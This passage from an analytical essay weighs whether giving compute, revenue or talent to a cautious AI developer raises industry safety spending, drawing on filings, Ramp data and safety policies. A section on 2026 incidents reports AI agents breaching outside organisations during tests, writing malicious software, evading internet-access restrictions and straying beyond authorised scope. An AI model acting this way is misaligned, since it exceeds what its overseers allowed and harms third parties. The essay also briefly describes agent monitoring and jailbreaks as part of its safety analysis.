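Under the terms in the filing, Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter. This exceeds the $2.469 billion operating loss that SpaceX's AI business had in a single quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026). It is about half the $7.72 billion that SpaceX put into AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* (2026).

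Parekh puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre at $50 billion or more. With a year of Anthropic's payments, $15 billion, SpaceX could build up to 0.3 gigawatts of new capacity, about as much as Colossus 1. But it would first have to pay for power and staff at the sites it rents out, and building takes a couple of years. The deal may therefore leave SpaceX with less compute in 2026 and more by 2028, in which case δ would start positive and later turn negative.

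The formula above also leaves out how Anthropic said it would use these chips. *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, said they were for inference, meaning running finished models for customers. Anthropic had been rationing access to Claude, and it raised its usage limits on the day it announced the deal. The extra capacity therefore affects safety and capability spending indirectly, through the revenue it brings in and the older chips it may free for research. Some of that revenue would probably have gone to OpenAI, since customers who hit a limit on Claude could switch to a competing model, so OpenAI may have lost more from the deal than SpaceX did.

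SpaceX's AI business doesn't appear to have suffered. The share of businesses on Ramp that pay it rose from 2.8 per cent in July to 6.3 per cent in October, and Kharazian says it has "an immense compute advantage". In November, Musk called the cost of serving its new agent, Grok Bot, unsustainably high relative to revenue. If demand for Grok keeps growing, SpaceX may want the rented chips back, and it could reclaim them under the 90-day clause.

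### Business customers

Ramp also publishes the share of businesses on its platform that pay each AI developer. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time, by 34.4 to 32.3 per cent. By October, Anthropic was at 44.8 per cent and OpenAI at 40.6.

Comparing these figures across months is risky, because Ramp has evidently revised its series. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) originally put OpenAI at 35.8 per cent and Anthropic at 14.3 per cent in October 2025. A year later, Freedom Bunker gave 40.6 and 16.6 per cent for the same month.

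Estimates of the displacement rate δ from this index depend heavily on the period. In April 2026, Ramp reported that Anthropic rose 3.8 percentage points and OpenAI fell 2.9, while the share of businesses paying for any AI hardly changed. That month alone gives a rate of about 0.76. Over the year to October, in the later version of the series, Anthropic gained 28.2 percentage points and OpenAI ended where it began, so the rate is zero.

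OpenAI's share stayed flat, but it might have grown if Anthropic hadn't existed. The October figures limit how many customers OpenAI could have lost this way. That month, 56.8 per cent of businesses paid for some AI and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI, so at most 16.2 per cent could have been paying Anthropic but not OpenAI. Even if all of them would otherwise have chosen OpenAI, OpenAI would have lost no more than 0.36 customers for each customer Anthropic had.

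Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, which covers January 2026, explains the large overlap. Most of Anthropic's new customers were existing OpenAI customers who had added a second supplier. About 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and each company was losing around 4 per cent of its customers a month. Ramp concluded that the race wasn't zero-sum, "at least not yet", but acknowledged that businesses might be trying both before settling on one.

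Customer counts are a poor guide to spending, however. One per cent of the businesses on Ramp account for about 80 per cent of the spending on the two companies. A large software company could move most of its work from OpenAI to Anthropic, keep a small OpenAI subscription, and count as a customer of both. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian says that the contracts he has heard about do little to stop customers from switching, and he questions how useful the adoption figures still are now that many businesses pay for several models.

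OpenAI's company-wide revenue still seems to have been growing. OpenAI says its annualised revenue grew by more than 70 per cent in the third quarter. Parekh gives annualised revenue as of July of more than $40 billion for OpenAI and more than $65 billion for Anthropic, though the two companies count revenue differently. OpenAI may well have grown more slowly than it would have without Anthropic, but being overtaken by Anthropic on Ramp did not shrink its budget for capability work.

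### The Pentagon agreement

In early 2026, Anthropic lost its contracts with the US Department of Defense after a dispute over terms, and OpenAI signed an agreement to supply models for classified use. Jordamøn writes that the number of people uninstalling ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent the day after OpenAI's deal became public, and that Claude was the most popular app in Apple's App Store by 1 March. Supporters of cautious developers could take this as evidence that the public will switch to a company that keeps to its principles.

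The evidence for a lasting transfer is weak. Jordamøn doesn't say in the newsletter who measured the uninstalls, and a 295 per cent rise can be small in absolute terms. If one user in a thousand normally removes the app on a given day, the rise brings that to about four in a thousand. Many who left may have used the free version, in which case OpenAI lost little revenue and saved the cost of serving them. By late 2026 OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users.

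Meanwhile, OpenAI gained other resources. It took over a military customer that Anthropic had served, and in the same week it announced $110 billion in new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The government also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so defence contractors had to certify that they didn't use its models in military work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Anthropic probably gained consumers from the episode, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have ended up with fewer resources overall.

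### Claude Fable 5's safeguards

A developer can also lose resources because of its caution. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a powerful and expensive model, in early June 2026. Mint reports that some Claude users balked at the model's guardrails, and that OpenAI was catching up by some measures.

The safeguards were only one of several possible causes. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Kharazian calls adoption of Fable 5 "mediocre". *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that he blamed the model's price and its data-retention requirements, which he attributed to regulators, and that he praised OpenAI's competing model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many businesses were also deciding that they didn't need the most advanced models for most tasks.

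Anthropic didn't lose business customers overall. Its share on Ramp was 42.4 per cent in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), and rose by 2.4 points by October, while OpenAI's rose by 1.1. But Freedom Bunker reports that token spending on Anthropic by Ramp's customers fell 13 per cent in September, while their total token spending barely changed. Most of what Anthropic lost that month therefore seems to have gone to other suppliers, so δ was probably close to 1. One month is weak evidence, though, and we can't tell from these figures whether customers objected to the safeguards or to the price.

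The harm from revenue lost to strict safeguards depends on where disappointed customers go. A customer who leaves Fable 5 for OpenAI moves revenue from Anthropic to a rival, while one who switches to a cheaper Anthropic model only reduces Anthropic's revenue. If the forum guess is right, losing a dollar this way makes the world worse only when more than 75 cents of it reaches rivals, even before counting any harm the safeguards prevent.

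## How much of an extra dollar goes to safety at each developer?

Moving a dollar from a rival to a cautious developer raises safety spending only if the cautious developer would spend more of it on safety than the rival would have. The earlier examples used invented shares of 10 and 2 per cent. Anthropic has published a figure for itself of about 6 per cent of its research compute, averaged over one week. But the case for a shift depends on the marginal share, which is how much of an extra dollar would go to safety, at both Anthropic and its competitors.

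### Anthropic's published figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly publish how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. According to Soni's report on the snapshot, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. The share was 12 per cent for research that AI systems carried out themselves.

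Both figures could be too low. Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Anthropic also cautions that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. But Gan notes that the 6 per cent rests on best-effort labels, and Anthropic chose which week to report.

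Anthropic filed a registration statement in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Gan calculates from it that paying customers accounted for at most 38 per cent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 per cent or more in that half-year went on research, model development, internal use and free users of Claude. If research took exactly 73 per cent, safety's 6 per cent of research compute would be about 4.4 per cent of all Anthropic's compute.

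According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. That is 55 cents per dollar of revenue. At most 15 cents of that went to serving paying customers, which leaves about 40 cents for everything else. If all 40 cents paid for research and the July week was typical, Anthropic spent roughly 2.4 cents of each dollar of revenue on safety compute. Salaries for safety staff would be additional.

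For comparison, Gan cites a 2024 article in *Science* in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because budgets include salaries and compute shares don't, but salaries would have to make a very large difference to close the gap between 6 and 33 per cent.

The parts of the filing that Gan quotes don't give a safety budget. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it plans and assesses as a whole rather than by workload. It says it has delayed releases and limited who could first use some models so that safety measures could keep pace. The share of compute spent on safety would not measure what Anthropic gives up through those delays.

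In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing is weak evidence of how the company will behave, because a prospectus is a sales document and an executive who intended to give up profits for safety would have a reason to mention it quietly. But investors who bought shares after reading it have been told to expect something close to a normal company, and they may object if Anthropic doesn't act like one.

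### Why an average share can mislead

In a company growing as fast as Anthropic, safety's share of an extra dollar can differ a lot from its average share of spending. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, according to Gan.

Suppose Anthropic's research compute also quadrupled, from 100 units to 400, and safety's share at the end was 6 per cent, or 24 units. If safety's share a year earlier was 12 per cent, or 12 units, it received 12 of the 300 added units, or 4 per cent. If its earlier share was 3 per cent, or 3 units, it received 21 of the added units, or 7 per cent. An average share of 6 per cent is therefore compatible with either a weakening or a growing commitment to safety, and a measurement from another year would show which it is.

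The filing shows this kind of gap for compute not used to serve paying customers, which went from at least 62 per cent of spending in 2025 to at least 73 per cent in early 2026. If the true shares equalled these minimums and the monthly bill had doubled between the two periods, 84 per cent of the added spending would have gone to this compute.

Even a marginal share measured over a year of growth might not predict what a developer does with an extra dollar from a particular supporter. It depends partly on the kind of resource:

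- **Investment.** Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of the filing and still held $131 billion. A company with that much cash probably isn't turning down safety projects for lack of money, so another dollar of investment may have almost no effect on them this year. Its main use would be to help pay for roughly $800 billion of compute commitments.
- **Compute.** Anthropic says demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. Safety researchers who are waiting for chips could use an extra unit immediately, if the company gave it to them.
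- **Revenue.** A new customer brings in money but also uses up compute, which is then unavailable for research of either kind until Anthropic can buy more.
- **Staff.** An engineer who joins a safety team raises its size by one, whatever the company's average. For someone choosing a job, the marginal share is close to all or nothing, unless the company would have filled the post anyway.

Each extra dollar spent on safety also buys less than the last. In Gan's model of a single developer, half of all learning about safety happens without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising that share from 5 to 10 per cent increases the rate of learning by only about a fifth. These values are assumptions, but some form of diminishing returns is likely.

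#### Counting the compute that serves customers

The displacement formula in the previous section left out compute that serves customers. Putting it back changes the result, because developers differ in how much of their compute they use for research. Gan cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, that research and development took about 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and about half of OpenAI's. (OpenAI's share had been about three quarters in 2024.)

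The table shows the effect of moving 100 units of compute from OpenAI to Anthropic. It uses those estimates, Anthropic's 6 per cent safety share, and the invented 2 per cent share for OpenAI.

| Use of compute | 100 units at OpenAI | 100 units at Anthropic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and other uses | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Capability research | 49 | 56.4 | +7.4 |
| Safety research | 1 | 3.6 | +2.6 |

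When compute moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, safety and capability research both grow, leaving less compute for customers. Capability research grows by almost three units for each added unit of safety research. Anthropic would have to devote at least 18 per cent of its research compute to safety to keep capability research from rising. The calculation uses average shares from different years, and the gap in research shares may not last, since OpenAI's share moved by about 25 percentage points in one year. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that taking compute from a less cautious rival must slow capability research.

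Gan thinks the filing shows that Anthropic holds compute back for research. The company calls itself "first and foremost a research lab", and it limits how much compute it sells to customers who would pay for more. It therefore seems to value a unit of research compute more than the revenue it would earn by selling that unit. Gan counts the benefit of staying ahead of rivals as part of that value.

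#### Moving compute inside a developer

A developer can also do more safety work without getting more resources. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and uses 4.4 for safety. If it gets ten more units and uses the same share for safety, it adds 0.44 units of safety work and as much as 6.9 of capability research. If it instead moves one existing unit from capability research to safety, it adds 1 unit of safety work and cuts capability research by 1 unit.

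Gan's paper is about this kind of reallocation. In its scenario, which starts with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 per cent of all compute lowers the chance to 58 per cent if the extra compute is taken from serving customers. If the developer does most of the extra safety work early, when it has less compute and weaker models to offer customers, the chance falls to about 51 per cent with the same loss of service. The starting risk is again an assumption, so the risk levels mean little, but the timing of the safety work changes them considerably.

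Whether compute for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research depends on how much compute research already gets. When research has a large share, losing one percentage point delays it little. Research becomes the better source once its share exceeds about 64 per cent. Anthropic's figure for that share was at least 62 per cent for 2025 and is at least 73 per cent for 2026, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should now take the compute from capability research. However, these figures count free users and internal use as research, so the true share could still be below 64 per cent.

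### The other developers

Much of the public evidence about the other developers concerns policies, publications and promises, which are poor substitutes for a budget.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has a panel of independent experts grade developers for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. No company scored above a D for "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for keeping control of very capable systems.

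The clearest division on this index is between the three leading American developers and the rest. Anthropic competes most directly with OpenAI, which is in the same group, and Jensen and colleagues found that helping the more concerned developer often backfires when the difference in concern is modest. If the grades reflect real concern, shifting compute and market share away from Meta or xAI would fit the strategy better than shifting them away from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The grades may not reflect real concern, since a company can improve its grade by publishing a policy, which costs very little compared with a week of training.

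*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares the share of each company's publications that concern safety with a ranking that it says people in AI safety generally believe. That ranking puts Anthropic first, followed by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, then Mistral, Meta and xAI. Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba are level with those last three or behind them.

Publications are the closest available measure of shared safety work, since rivals can't use research that they can't read, but they are a bad measure of a developer's priorities. Suppose a company completes 30 safety projects and 70 capability projects in a year. Safety makes up 30 per cent of its papers if it publishes everything, but 75 per cent if it withholds all but 10 of the capability projects to avoid helping its rivals. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish capabilities work,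 so its publications overstate the share of its research that goes to safety. A Chinese developer that publishes its models and training methods looks less focused on safety by comparison.

Counts of safety staff have similar problems, and they go out of date quickly. In August 2024, Fortune quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that departures had cut the number to about 16. Several of those who left went to Anthropic. Some of the difference between the two companies therefore comes from staff moving from one to the other, which benefits the industry only if they do better work in their new jobs.

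#### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The commitment was unusually specific, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have kept it. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation never came near 20 per cent.

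By then the team had broken up. Jan Leike, who co-led it and later joined Anthropic, resigned that month and wrote that his team had been struggling for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the share of each extra dollar going to safety would have changed little, because the pledge covered only compute the company had already secured. If OpenAI's compute doubled each year, reserving a fifth of the 2023 amount would take 20 per cent of its compute in the first year but only 2.5 per cent in the fourth. A supporter who wants growth to fund safety work would need a pledge that covers future compute.

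### Which work counts as safety?

The figures above all depend on what someone chose to count as safety. If 10 per cent of Anthropic's research compute advanced safety and capability equally, crediting half of it to safety would raise the reported share from 6 to 11 per cent without any change in the company's research.

Monitoring is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities spending. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform in August 2026. According to Soni, the company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. The screening makes Anthropic's own systems less dangerous, but it also makes it practical to run 30,000 agents, many of which are presumably working on better models. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its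 research and development*, describes the 6 to 12 per cent as spending on safety monitoring, while Soni describes it as safety work in general. If Ghaffary's narrower description is right, very little of this compute went to research that other developers could use.

Knowing whether safety research also advances capability may matter more than measuring how good the research is. Gan considers a regulator that has to fix a developer's compute shares before it knows how safety research works. In the worst case, the chance of catastrophe is 5.9 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known. Finding out in advance whether safety work also advances capability would eliminate that increase, but finding out whether it is unproductive wouldn't reduce it. This is because safety work with capability benefits causes less delay, so the regulator could have required more of it.

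*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every task its chips perform, with details such as the type of work, the user, the model and the number of chip-hours. The company would then sort the log into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals. In the paper's example disclosures, capability research takes 66 per cent of compute without restrictions and 20 per cent under an agreement to slow down.

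Dean and Larsen don't think simple logging would be enough, because companies under pressure would relabel their work. They estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, which would be enough to detect a fall from 66 to 20 per cent. But if they mean percentage points of total compute, the error would be larger than Anthropic's entire safety share, and the audit couldn't tell a cautious developer from an unconcerned one by that share.

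### Does concern survive growth?

A supporter who gives a developer resources today is also betting on how the company will behave once it is larger. Anthropic is a good case to examine because its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it was a year earlier.

#### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

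Critics such as Matuschak had expected something like this. Anthropic's defence is that stopping alone wouldn't work. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, argues that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants any pause to be verifiable. According to Fudan University's summary of the reasoning, a laboratory that halts while its competitors advance loses its technical and commercial position without making the world much safer.

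The defence is reasonable but incomplete. In Gan's race between three developers, restraint by one developer alone still achieved more than a quarter of what restraint by all three would have, and Anthropic gave up a promise to restrain itself in this way.

The new rule also makes Anthropic's caution depend on its position relative to its rivals. Extra resources might give it a reason to pause under this policy if they put it clearly ahead, but not if they only bring it level. Supporters who were counting on the old pledge now need Anthropic to have a clear lead.

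Risk reports are a weaker constraint than a promise to stop, and their value depends on whether outsiders can check them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It notes that the risk report relies substantially on evidence Anthropic hasn't made public.

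#### Incidents and training pauses

Both leading companies had serious accidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found in an August investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models wrote a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

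Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted cyber tests with outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

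OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. This time it paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

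These pauses don't show that one company is much more concerned about safety than the other. OpenAI's September pause was apparently the broadest, but OpenAI had also had the worse accident. Both companies paused after their systems had done harm or slipped past a restriction, and even a developer that cared only about its reputation might do that. A pause that hurt a company's business, made before anything had gone wrong, would be better evidence of unusual concern.

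A pause can reduce a developer's research compute by an amount comparable to its safety budget. If a developer stopped all its research for two weeks and left the chips idle, it would lose nearly 4 per cent of its research compute for the year, compared with the 6 per cent that Anthropic reports for safety work. The actual pauses used up less than this, because each company stopped only some activities and could use the chips for others. Still, two developers with identical safety budgets could differ considerably in how much progress they give up for safety, and their accounts wouldn't show the difference.

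Other companies have also accepted delays. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had postponed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, although he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

#### Calls to slow down, and a faster Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Days later, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Ghaffary reports that Amodei wanted government regulation and industry support for a slowdown, while Altman and the head of Nvidia argued that companies could pace themselves safely.

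Mowshowitz reads the October filing as confirming that Anthropic won't slow down by itself. On his reading, it will admit outside evaluators, but will accept other measures only if they apply across the industry. He also says that Anthropic's central business plan is for AI systems to improve their successors, and that the filing warns of losing to rivals if this fails. Amodei's essay and the filing can both be sincere, because a company can prefer that everyone slow down and still race when others don't. Even so, supporters of Anthropic are giving extra resources to a developer that is currently racing.

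There is also evidence that Anthropic is developing AI faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used staff interviews and internal data on unreleased models. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its main finding is that Anthropic is improving its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Globaia adds that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and that METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI's help with research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

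Whether AI speeds up safety or capability research more may matter as much as how a developer divides its budget between them. If AI doubles what capability researchers achieve with each unit of compute and does nothing for safety researchers, the balance between the two kinds of output shifts as much as if safety's share had dropped from 6 per cent to about 3 per cent. AI probably helps safety research too, and safety's 12 per cent share of AI-run research suggests that safety gets more than its usual portion of that help.

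METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this makes the assessment harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Both points are true, so when a cautious developer guards its methods more closely, supporters of the strategy have to take more of its caution on trust.

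#### Money and control

Commercial success makes delaying a model for safety more expensive, but also easier to afford. Anthropic's revenue grew from about $60 million a week in the second quarter of 2025 to about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026, when it totaled $16.8 billion. A week's delay doesn't cost a full week's revenue, since customers can keep using the old model, but the same delay now puts roughly 20 times as much money at risk. Anthropic also made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, in the spring of 2026, and a profitable company can pay for delays without first persuading investors to fund them.

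Whether a developer will spend extra money on safety depends on who controls it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that this status could lead some investors to value the shares less. The status allows the directors to give up profit for safety, but they decide how much.

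According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders hold a special class of shares that will let them largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its mission. The trust takes over once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety one. This arrangement protects the company's caution from new shareholders better than an ordinary listing would. It also makes that caution depend on a few people who have become extremely rich from Anthropic's growth, and whose successors might see the danger differently.

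The record so far doesn't show whether Anthropic's concern about safety has changed or its circumstances have. It may have dropped its pause pledge because it had come to care more about revenue, or because it still feared a catastrophe but had concluded that its rivals wouldn't stop. Anthropic was willing to lose Pentagon contracts over terms of use and to sell a model with unpopular safeguards, which suggests that it is still somewhat concerned, though neither choice required it to slow its research.

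### What would settle the shares?

The most useful evidence would be a repeated measurement with fixed definitions. If Anthropic published the same compute breakdown for July 2027, anyone could calculate how much of the added compute went to safety. An outside auditor should decide which work counts as safety and which as capability, and the figures should list mixed work separately so that readers can see how much the result depends on the classification.

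The accounts would need to include spending on salaries as well as compute, and to separate safety work that protects only the developer's own models from work that it publishes. A developer could spend much of each extra dollar on safety and still add nothing to shared safety work.

Sudden changes in resources could show how a developer uses an extra unit of compute or money. For example, weekly compute figures from before and after Anthropic's Colossus 1 deal would show whether safety researchers received any of the compute the deal freed, and how quickly. If a developer that lost chips or revenue cut safety work first, safety's share of its marginal resources would be higher than safety's share of its total resources. Taking resources from that developer would then do more harm than its modest safety budget suggests.

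Comparable figures from a rival are just as important, because the argument depends on a difference between developers in how much of an extra dollar goes to safety. Anthropic has called on other developers to publish the same measurements. It expects its own numbers to change if the industry agrees to slow down, so figures collected during a race would have to be collected again under an agreement.

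## Do rivals adopt the safety practices of a successful cautious developer?

If a cautious developer's success led other companies to copy its safeguards, it could make them safer without taking resources from them. This is the "race to the top" that Karnofsky described, and Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy lists it among the policy's original aims. The neutrality theorem predicts nearly the opposite for shared safety work, because a developer that cares about the total amount of that work can do less when a rival does more.

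A cautious developer's success could spread good safety practices in four ways. Customers might demand safety from every supplier. Rivals might copy a safeguard once someone has shown that it is affordable. Published methods might reduce the extra money, time or performance that every developer gives up for safety. And a rich, respected developer might persuade governments to make its practices compulsory. So far, rivals have mostly copied visible practices that required little money or effort. Some of the copying happened before Anthropic had much of the market, and accidents and governments often gave rivals other reasons to act.

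### When rivals match and when they free-ride

When a rival free-rides on a published safety test instead of building its own, one developer's work replaces another's. Economists call such contributions strategic substitutes.

When outsiders judge developers by comparison, safety contributions are strategic complements, meaning that when one developer does more or less, the other does too. Suppose each week of testing before a release costs a developer $10 million, and customers' reaction to its testing less than a cautious developer costs it $2 million times the square of the gap in weeks. Its best choice is to stay 2.5 weeks behind, where slightly more testing would cost as much as it saves. If the cautious developer tests for eight weeks, the other developer tests for 5.5, and if the cautious developer cuts its testing to four weeks, the other cuts to 1.5.

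Market strength sets the size of the punishment in this example. If the cautious developer has enough chips to serve only half of the customers who want to switch, the punishment halves and the rival tests for three weeks instead of 5.5, which widens the gap to five weeks.

When a developer publishes a solution to a safety problem, rivals may stop researching that problem but apply the solution to their own models. Their safety budgets would then shrink while their models became safer.

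Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make developers more likely to match each other's care:

- They trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- A developer loses little if it is careful and the others aren't.
- A developer gains little by being careless while the others are careful.
- They all lose a lot if nobody is careful.

A company loses little by publishing a policy it can revise later, even if rivals ignore it, but it could lose its competitive position by pausing for a long time. If this reasoning is right, policies will spread more easily than pauses.

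### What customers reward

Customers push developers to fix some problems. *Don't rely on a race to the top* gives the example of untrustworthy model behavior that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wanted. Once one company finds a fix, the other is under pressure to find one quickly. But the essay argues that an "adoption problem" remains, because competition doesn't get every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices. The last company to adopt a safeguard matters most if the least careful developer can cause a catastrophe by itself.

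Customers also respond mainly to failures they can see. Askell and colleagues note that buyers can learn how safe a product is from the harm it does after release, which would be too late in a catastrophe. Even for everyday failures, Tsoy finds that the company supplying a model may invest too little in safety, because it isn't paid for all the benefit to the businesses that use the model. In Tsoy's analysis, a legal minimum would raise this investment, although a strict one could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

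The evidence on what customers want is mixed. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) takes Claude's App Store surge after the Pentagon dispute as a sign that consumers may reward safety. But a few months later, some customers objected to the guardrails on Claude Fable 5. People may approve of a company turning down a military contract but still dislike guardrails that block their own requests.

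Customers also have difficulty telling whose models are safer. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published the results, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports, but the results gave customers no simple ranking. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's reasoning models at least as well aligned as its own, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but weaker against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

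### Safety policies and bioweapon safeguards

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. No company had published such a policy before, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic counts both as successes for the race to the top.

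Anthropic's market share can't explain much of why its rivals adopted similar safety policies. In 2023 it was a far smaller business than OpenAI or Google, and few customers choose a chatbot based on its maker's risk policy. There were also other influences. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been developing the idea of such policies and advised Anthropic on it. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. Anthropic probably influenced the form of these policies, since its rivals also tied safeguards to levels of capability, but through being early rather than through market share.

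Safeguards against biological weapons are a better example of rivals adopting an affordable practice. In May 2025, Anthropic began using stricter protections that include classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It reports that the cost was reasonable and that some other companies have since added similar classifiers. Those companies may have copied Anthropic, or they may have reached the same solution separately because their models became dangerous at about the same time. Transformer's *Going in blind* describes a similar convergence in February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within an hour of each other. Both companies said they couldn't rule out certain dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI added precautions against hacking for that reason.

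Safeguards may not stay affordable. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that can't adopt a safeguard alone can't show rivals that the safeguard is affordable.

### Published methods

Anthropic researchers published constitutional AI in December 2022, before the company released Claude to the public. In this technique, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and AI feedback replaces some human ratings. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee and colleagues at Google found AI feedback about as good as human feedback for training models to summarise text and hold conversations. Tsoy's 2026 paper lists AI feedback among the ordinary ways to gather data for safety training. AI feedback is also cheaper than paying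 people to rate answers, so a rival might adopt it to save money, and could spend the savings on capability.

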